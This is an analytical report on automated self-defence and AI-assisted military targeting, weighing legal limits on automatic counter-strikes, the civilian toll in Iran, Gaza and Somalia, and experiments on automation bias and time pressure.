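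Whether the strike is necessary depends largely on how many missiles the launcher has left and how quickly it can reload. If it holds four missiles and has fired one, destroying it could prevent three more launches, and a two-minute delay may be too long. If it holds only one and takes an hour to reload, leaders have time to call the neighbour and look for other launchers. A machine might recognise the type of launcher, but it also needs to detect whether other launchers are about to fire.

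Identifying the attacker can take much longer than finding the launch point. South Korea needed several weeks to attribute the sinking of one of its warships to North Korea. An aggressor can also launch a cyberattack from computers it has taken over in a third country, hoping that an automatic counter-attack will start a war between that country and the victim. Deeks, Lubell and Murray suggest that a state which can't identify its attacker may perhaps act to halt the attack but go no further. They leave open whether the state could bomb a server farm that was causing deadly explosions if the host country denied responsibility and refused to shut the servers down.

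Before bombing the 40 bases, the defender has to know that the neighbour's government is responsible, that more attacks are likely, and that a smaller response wouldn't stop them. It also has to estimate the harm from the whole campaign. Software could count launches, assess the damage at the naval base and identify which bases took part, but it could not determine in five minutes whether the government would stop if asked. Roscini notes that a state should normally demand that the attacks stop before using force, unless doing so would be futile.

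| Response | What the defender must know | What a machine could establish in minutes | What would often remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down the missile | That it is a weapon and where it will land | Speed, path and likely impact point | Whether an unusual object is a civilian aircraft |
| Strike the launcher | That an armed attack is continuing, who controls the launcher and who is nearby | Launch point and perhaps the type of launcher | Whether the launch was deliberate and who ordered it |
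| Bomb 40 bases | Which state is responsible, what it will do next and why less force would fail | Number of launches, damage and some of the bases used | The government's intentions and the chance of a settlement |

A larger attack may justify a larger response. If 300 missiles were in the air and dozens of launchers were preparing to fire again, attacking 40 bases might be the only way to prevent further launches. A state may also answer a series of attacks with one larger operation if ending them requires it. In the Falklands War of 1982, by contrast, Britain was fighting over occupied islands and generally refrained from attacking military targets on the Argentine mainland.

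### Approving a response before the attack

Kleczkowska sees no legal reason to rule out in advance the use of autonomous weapons in self-defence. A machine's response follows from choices people made when they programmed and activated it, so its legality depends mainly on those choices. But she thinks compliance can be assured only in situations the programmers foresaw. Deeks and her colleagues consider a looser test, under which people needn't predict every step a system takes if its programming reliably keeps the whole response within the law. They acknowledge that such a response would be harder to explain afterwards.

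Roscini objects that necessity and proportionality apply throughout a response, and that software may be unable to judge what is "reasonable" or "excessive" in new circumstances. The attacker may stop, or the UN Security Council may take effective measures, which would suspend the right of self-defence. Someone must therefore be able to interrupt an automatic response. Roscini concedes that proportionality is easier to code on the quantitative reading, because a machine can compare numbers of missiles and damaged buildings more easily than it can judge what will end a war.

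Preset limits can partly help keep a fast response proportionate. A fixed response can be proportionate to an attack nobody has seen if it would be proportionate to the smallest attack that could trigger it. Interception usually passes this test, but a plan to bomb 40 bases after any missile landed would fail, since the missile might hit an empty runway. Planners could make the response smaller or require at least 100 missiles to land before it begins, but both changes weaken the threat against minor attacks. An opponent who learned of the threshold might fire 90 missiles to stay below it. Even if 100 missiles landed, that would not show that a counter-attack was still necessary, because the attack might already have ended.

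Deeks, Lubell and Murray would limit automatic responses to the smallest effect needed to halt an attack until a person can evaluate the attack. An alarm would alert people when an exchange was escalating, and political and military leaders would decide on any wider counter-offensive. They proposed this mainly for cyber operations, which can move too fast for people to intervene. Two automatic defences might draw their states into an armed conflict before either government noticed. Under the same limit, a system could intercept the missile in the example, but could automatically strike the launcher only if no lesser force would prevent another launch.

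Leys proposes more specific limits for autonomous weapons in a crisis:

- A swarm of drones should absorb the first blow before firing back, unless the attack threatens human life.
- A simple radio link should tell weapons whether their country is at war, so that they don't fight on after a ceasefire.
- A weapon that loses all contact should return to a defensive setting after a fixed time, such as 72 hours.
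- Before firing in anticipation of an attack, a system should save all the data behind its decision.

The first limit weakens the defence only a little if it rules out a missile that would destroy five drones out of 100, but much more if the missile would destroy 80. The limit has an exception for human life, so it wouldn't stop the defender from protecting the naval base. Saved data would help a state meet its burden of proof, but even a complete record from one ship's sensors might not show who laid a mine.

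Planners can also limit the types of target in advance. In peacetime, they can establish that a base launches missiles, or that an oil platform directs attacks on shipping. They can exclude power stations and set a maximum distance from the border. On the day of an attack, leaders could approve three or 30 bases from the prepared list, depending on what was happening.

This would be much faster than planning from scratch, but the opponent could still hope that leaders would hesitate. A government might want to remove that hope by letting a machine decide, particularly if it feared hypersonic missiles. *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), also by Deeks, warns that this could amount to delegating the decision to start a war, which a country's laws may not allow its leader to do.

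## What happened to civilians where targeting was accelerated

Armed forces have used software to find targets once fighting has begun, though no government is known to have let software start a war. Three campaigns have left enough evidence to examine how civilians fared: the US war on Iran in 2026, Israel's war in Gaza from October 2023, and US strikes in Somalia after December 2017.

A faster targeting cycle is only one possible reason for the civilian deaths in these campaigns. If reviewers had too little time, a larger share of strikes should have hit the wrong target. If the problem was the number of strikes, that share could have stayed the same while deaths rose in proportion. If the data was bad, more time would not have helped reviewers who checked only that data. Permissive rules would have led to strikes that hit the intended person or building but killed more bystanders than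 commanders would once have accepted.

### Iran: how a school became a target

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help and 13,000 within a month. After the first day, they struck an average of about 410 a day. Senior US officials said Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

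On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, although Washington has not formally accepted responsibility. A US official told reporters in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). The Associated Press reached the same conclusion in a reconstruction published in July. The UN mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled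 out both an errant missile and collateral damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The missiles apparently hit where their planners had aimed them, so the mistake must have been made before launch.

Satellite images show that the school once stood inside the compound, less than 100 yards from a naval installation. A wall appeared between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and that Google Earth images show an outdoor play area from as early as 2017. Anyone who compared old and new images could therefore have noticed the change about nine years before the strike.

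The main sources for what happened next are officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to reporters. An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the military's systems were not connected and the people choosing targets missed the note, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026. It reported that the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The New York Times (2026) suggested that nobody had corrected the listing partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy.

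Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the school was one of them. Bloomberg's sources said that the sites Maven recommended for the first day included the school. They also said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes rather than the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts.

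Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth greatly reduced it. In *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reported that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

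### Whether software or people were at fault

Some of the people involved reject the emphasis on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working with outdated information. Reviewers who never compared current satellite photos with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

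These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's. Maven could have handled the database entry as designed and still have recommended a school, because the entry was wrong. Whether that was a software fault depends on whether the system should have checked the entry against recent images. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. But a person who sees only the recommendation and the database entry it came from can't independently check either.

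Reports differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reported that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Nobody has published evidence that Claude proposed the school as a target.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, which EconoTimes describes as directing an attack at a civilian object. The White House and the State Department rejected its findings. Whether a misidentification can amount to this crime depends largely on what the people responsible knew, or could have known and chose not to find out, and not on whether the expected harm was excessive. If a staff believes a school is a naval building, it will assume the people inside are military personnel.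 The strike then appears to pass the proportionality test, because the expected civilian harm looks small and the military advantage looks real, and only verification could have caught the error.

The planners probably had time to compare old and new images of each site. If each comparison takes ten minutes, 1,000 sites need about 167 hours of work, or one twelve-hour shift for 14 analysts. The building could not move, and the United States and Israel chose the day of the attack. The strike therefore resembles the warehouse case with a surprise opening attack, where planners can check beforehand. The entry had been wrong for about a decade, so a lack of time on 28 February would be a weak excuse for the error.

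Outdated databases contributed to a similar failure long before Maven, without AI or a pace of a thousand targets a day. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms procurement office but had its location wrong. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets held the embassy's correct address, although it had moved there years earlier. An intelligence officer had raised doubts before the strike, but it went ahead.

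Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, made a point similar to O'Connor's. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. Minab fits this description. Bad data caused the mistake, and speed, volume and missing staff are the most likely reasons nobody caught it before the launch.

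### What an audit of the first day could show

One known mistake in 1,000 targets would be an error rate of 0.1 per cent, but that rate excludes any mistakes that went unnoticed. The world knows about the school because more than 150 people died there. A missile that destroys an empty house, listed years ago as a militia office, may attract no attention. Other strikes on the same day were also disputed. The UN mission accused the United States of killing 22 civilians in Lamerd with missiles that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, though Central Command denies responsibility.

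The Pentagon could estimate the true error rate by drawing 200 of the first day's targets at random and asking analysts who don't know the results to check each one against images from that week. If they found four mistakes, the rate would be around 2 per cent. If targets approved in minutes had a higher error rate than similar targets that staff had studied for longer, that would suggest that speed was a cause. If errors clustered in records that nobody had updated for years, regardless of how long staff reviewed them, data would be the main problem. Comparing targets that civilian-harm specialists had seen with those they had not would show how the staff cuts affected the error rate.

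Comparing targeting with and without Maven would be much harder. Hudson says the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them, which leaves hardly any strikes without Maven to compare.

The Pentagon has published none of this. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July the Associated Press noted that there was still no final accounting (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

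### What Central Command changed

Central Command has changed its procedures and worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more open-source information, such as public signs of civilian activity, and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

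These changes address the reported errors fairly directly. A system that compared the database entry with public images of a playground should have flagged the school. The changes also support Schmitt's argument that software can bring overlooked information to an analyst's attention. Central Command introduced these checks within months, in the middle of a war, which weakens any claim that they were impractical in February.

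The weak point is the database, because Maven can flag an outdated entry but cannot correct the military's authoritative records by itself, so someone has to act on the flag. If the software flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets and each took an hour to resolve, analysts would need 50 hours. A commander in a hurry could provide more analysts, drop the 50 doubtful targets or tell the staff to ignore the flags. Central Command has not published how often the new checks find mistakes or how many they miss. The reported changes are to software and procedure, and do not include restoring the civilian-harm staff.

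Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". The changes reported after Minab suggest that he is right about the lack of demand, since Central Command got them once it asked and few of them needed a technical breakthrough.

### Gaza: the machine's list and the commander's limit

More people have described how Israel used software in Gaza, but outsiders can check less of what they said. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and a sample check had found it wrong about one time in ten. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the review often only confirmed that the person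 was a man. At that error rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake. It is not known how many of them Israeli forces attacked.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said analysts must examine each target independently, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It has been more open about Gospel, which suggests buildings and other sites to attack. In November 2023 it announced on its website that the system was producing targets at a fast pace.

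The claim about 20 seconds is the best-known detail and among the least certain. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that soldiers had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction before the war, but only one after it began. Some researchers have since doubted that operators had only seconds, because finding even one confirming report is a separate step that can take much longer. But the Post also quoted a soldier who said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Both accounts can be accurate if practice varied between units and weeks, or if, as Schmitt argued, the 20 seconds covered only one of several steps.

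Either way, the drop from two confirmations to one was a rule change that commanders could have made without AI. So was the increase in the number of civilians they were willing to put at risk. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier wars, officers had usually approved strikes only when they expected no civilian harm or a risk to about five people, and had rarely accepted a risk to ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said it had continued to follow the law.

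The newspaper also reported that staff often estimated the number of civilians present using a simple model based on mobile phone use across a wider neighbourhood. In earlier campaigns they had more often watched the building itself. The model is quick, but a district average is a poor guide to how many people are in one house. If 30 relatives have taken shelter in a home and the district's average is six, the estimate is a fifth of the true number, and the strike appears to fall well below a limit of 20. In this case the faster method would directly distort the proportionality assessment, whereas in Minab the error came before the assessment.

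A comparison with Israel's 2014 war in Gaza gives a rough idea of how much of the death toll the number of targets explains. The Guardian reported in December 2023 that Israel had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, against 5,000 to 6,000 in the 51 days of the 2014 war, about four times the daily pace. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 11,000 deaths by day 35, and a UN commission counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths in 2014. That is about 0.7 deaths per target in 2023 and 0.4 in 2014. At the 2014 rate, 15,000 targets would have meant roughly 6,000 deaths, so the larger number of targets alone does not explain the other 5,000 or so.

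These figures are crude because both totals include fighters and people killed in ground combat, the military may have counted targets differently in each case, and the choice of bombs also affects the number killed. Still, the rise in deaths per target is what one would expect from looser limits, poorer estimates or hastier checks. The first two are better documented than the third.

The causes also reinforced each other. If intelligence officers can find only 50 low-ranking fighters a year, a limit of 20 civilian deaths per fighter permits up to 1,000 civilian deaths a year. If software helps them find 100 a day, the same limit permits up to 2,000 a day. A commander set the limit, as defenders of the software can correctly say, but it would have applied to far fewer strikes without a long list of low-ranking suspects.

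According to The New York Times, Israel tightened some of its rules from November 2023 and halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. This change allows a rough test of the rules' effect. If Lavender and Gospel stayed in use and deaths per strike fell soon afterwards, the looser rules had probably caused much of the earlier harm to civilians. An investigator would have to allow for the ground invasion, the flight of civilians from northern Gaza and the military's decision to conserve ammunition, which all happened around the same time. Only the Israeli military has the records for a better comparison, which would match people nominated by Lavender with people nominated by analysts in the same week, under the same limit, and count how many in each group turned out not to be fighters.

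### Somalia: before and after Maven

The Somali case has the clearest baseline. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which draws on a book about the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Airwars compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The deaths are the minimum that Airwars documented, and the deaths per strike are calculated from the other numbers.

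| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, because 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, but that rise is less certain. Civilians were reportedly harmed in about nine of the first 64 strikes and in at least 31 of the next 153, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in four if the underlying risk had not changed. A single strike that kills ten people can also change the average considerably.

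The increase in strikes has several possible explanations. One of Maven's aims was to find more targets. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike, even without new software.

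Maven may also have been little used at first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong. Maven therefore probably played no part in some of the strikes counted as "after Maven". The early version also did much less than the one used against Iran. It labelled objects in drone footage, and Palantir's platform for handling whole target lists came later.

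Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* states in a subtitle that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a more modest claim than the title's. The Somali figures support the subtitle's claim, but they don't show that Maven increased the harm. The article names other factors and says that the Pentagon's secrecy makes AI's role almost impossible to establish. Palantir answered in general terms that its technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war.

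Even the death count is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that, up to February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Airwars relies on what people report from places that few investigators can reach, so its minimum count may be too low in both periods. If reporting improved after 2017, part of the measured rise would come from better counting.

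Individual cases suggest that AI detection can both endanger and protect civilians, although nobody can test what would have happened otherwise. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends, both killed, had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, better detection led to an attack on civilians that would not otherwise have happened, because the software could find a vehicle but could not tell who was in it. However, a member of the Maven team argued that the software would have saved the ten civilians killed in a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul, which Maven had not supported.

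A more useful comparison in Somalia would start after the rules changed. If deaths per strike had already risen between the new rules and Maven's arrival, the rules would be the more likely cause. But that period lasted less than a year and included few strikes. Maven's later expansion offers more data. By Kraus's account, it reached more than 60 sites during 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Researchers could compare sites that received it early with sites that did not yet have it, under similar rules and in the same months. The case against the software would be much stronger if civilian harm per strike rose only where it was in use. If harm fell there, its defenders would have evidence they now lack.

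Such a study would need a record of which strikes used AI, and the military may not have kept one. In February 2024 US aircraft struck targets in Iraq, and Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly linked the software to individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that when AI's role came up again, Central Command said it "did not know".

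## What experiments show about people deciding with AI advice

After the Minab strike, Bloomberg's sources said that some staff had trusted Maven too much. Investigators can seldom test such a claim using records of real strikes, because nobody writes down what a reviewer would have decided without the software. In an experiment, researchers can record a participant's unaided answer, give advice they know to be right or wrong, and ask again. A participant who gives up a right answer for a wrong one shows automation bias, while one who keeps a wrong answer after receiving the right one may be showing algorithm aversion.

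### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. They then had ten or seven seconds to judge each of ten more, which were partly hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right, however the adviser was described.

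Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate what they know. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too easily, and people who know a lot can better judge when to question it.

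A changed answer isn't always a mistake, though, because half the advice was right. The estimate for the best-informed people is also based on only 25 of the 9,000 participants, those who answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. Participants who had failed every practice round changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

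### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets, who will become US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

They measured automation bias in only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both figures are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this error. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals,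 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. It draws two conclusions that the published counts do not support. The first is that people reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. The second is that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to take good advice.

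Four of the nine versions of each round included AI advice. With five easy rounds each, the 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, and the 702 members of the public about 1,560. The paper's totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to these estimates, so they must cover every easy trial with AI advice, including those in which the participant and the AI already agreed. Half the advice was right, so halving the totals gives the approximate figures below.

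| Easy rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Trials with wrong advice (about half) | 796 | 258 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 143 (18%) | 20 (8%) |
| Trials with right advice (about half) | 796 | 258 |
| Kept their answer, labelled "aversion" | 718 (90%) | 229 (89%) |
| Switched to the right answer | 78 (10%) | 29 (11%) |

Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the test, correct advice contradicted their first answer in only about 59 of 258 trials, and they accepted the correction in 29 of those, or about half. In most of the 229 cases labelled aversion, cadets would then have been right from the start and kept an answer that agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. They don't report how accurate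 the first answers were in the test rounds, so the true rate of aversion is unknown. Cadets may even have taken good advice more readily than the public did, since they made slightly more corrections per trial and probably had fewer wrong answers to correct.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people tried AI chatbots for the first time in between. The cadets attend an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and earned a small bonus in a course. Most importantly, nobody assigned the training at random. West Point selects its cadets before training them, and may select people who are already hard to sway.

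Knowledge of AI, as the survey measured it, doesn't obviously explain the difference between the cadets and the public either. The cadets scored much higher on the index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but in the adjusted analysis, being at West Point predicted whether someone followed wrong advice and the index did not.

The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent. Participants could be misled only if their first answer was right, so the cadets probably had more chances to make the error, and the real gap may be wider than the published one. But people who are good at a task also have good reason to trust their own judgement, so the gap may reflect skill at recognising aircraft more than skill at judging AI. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five untimed rounds are a crude measure of skill.

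Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did make sensible use of the information they had. But in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other one, so cadets gained nothing by relying on the description. An army that teaches officers to rely on test results also has to make sure the tests predict how a system performs in the field.

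Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, which is a bigger obstacle to applying the result. If 2 per cent of a real system's targets are mistakes, a reviewer will see about 49 good recommendations for every bad one and may stop looking for mistakes. A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' 8 per cent could therefore be too low for a staff that has worked with a reliable system for months.

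### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. It is the best-known case of a crew acting against correct data from its own computer. The ship's Aegis system had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew reported that it was a fighter descending towards them.

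Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, but the term is imprecise here. The US Navy's investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. On that reading, the crew expected an attack and misread the data to fit, rather than weighing the computer's output and rejecting it.

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence crews made the opposite mistake when they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to errors in the system's automated tracking and identification, combined with an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified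 the aircraft if the crew had held fire.

Telling crews to trust their computers more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped the Tornado. Neither the *Vincennes* crew nor the Patriot crew had an independent way to check their beliefs in the time available. On the *Vincennes*, someone had to notice that the altitude readings were rising. At the Patriot battery, a second radar or a call to another unit might have shown that the "missile" was a friendly aircraft.

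### When the user can't check the advice

The easy rounds at West Point resemble the better case, in which the answer is visible to anyone who looks carefully. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied the worse case. In its first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember the symbol, hear a robot's opinion and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random in half the trials.

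When the AI disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72 per cent to 54 per cent, little better than chance. The cadets reversed less often, even when the rates are compared on a similar basis. If their first answers were as accurate as their answers in practice, wrong AI advice contradicted a right answer in about 199 trials, and they changed their answer in 20 of them, or 10 per cent.

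The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce real targeting procedures. But a participant who had forgotten the symbol had nothing else to consult, whereas a cadet could look at the wing again. The reviewers at Central Command may have been in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants, if they had only Maven's recommendation and the database entry behind it. Better training in scepticism would not have given them other evidence to check, such as a recent photograph of the playground.

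Participants in both experiments committed to an answer before they heard the advice. In a targeting cell, the software's nomination usually comes first, so the reviewer may never form a separate opinion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding rather than after. A commander who wants speed would therefore show the recommendation first, but would then have no record of what the reviewer thought without it.

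### What a shorter deadline changes

The aircraft experiments can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a fully hidden feature, and they always came last.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) varied only the viewing time. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3 per cent of the time, and gave a final answer. They changed their minds in 17.7 per cent of trials after two seconds of viewing and in 14.8 per cent after ten.

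Most of this extra reliance was sensible, because it is reasonable to rely more on a good system when hurrying makes people less accurate. After two seconds, people scored about 63 per cent alone and 78 per cent with the system's help. After ten seconds, they scored about 68 and 80 per cent, so the advice made up for more than half of the accuracy they lost by hurrying.

When the system was wrong, its advice cut participants' accuracy by 44 per cent of its starting level after a two-second look and by 31 per cent after ten seconds. This could be chance, because the system made only two errors at each speed. At every speed, people with the system's help still did worse than the system alone, because they missed some of its errors and sometimes overruled it when it was right.

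In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the specialists' overall accuracy, but in about 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

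This experiment comes closest to testing Dorsey's concern that a number on a screen will pull a commander's own estimate towards it. The AI's figure influenced the specialists' final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. If a similar effect occurred in collateral damage estimation, a planner who would have expected 18 casualties at the clinic, but gave equal weight to the software's figure of six, would estimate 12. This is one small medical study, but the specialists were working within their own field, unlike the people in most such experiments.

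Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI as mixed, with some studies reporting less reliance when time was short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites research in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time to decide. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programmers using AI tools, therefore overstates the case when it calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust". A hurried person may accept the AI's answer, but may also stick with their own first answer because reconsidering takes time.

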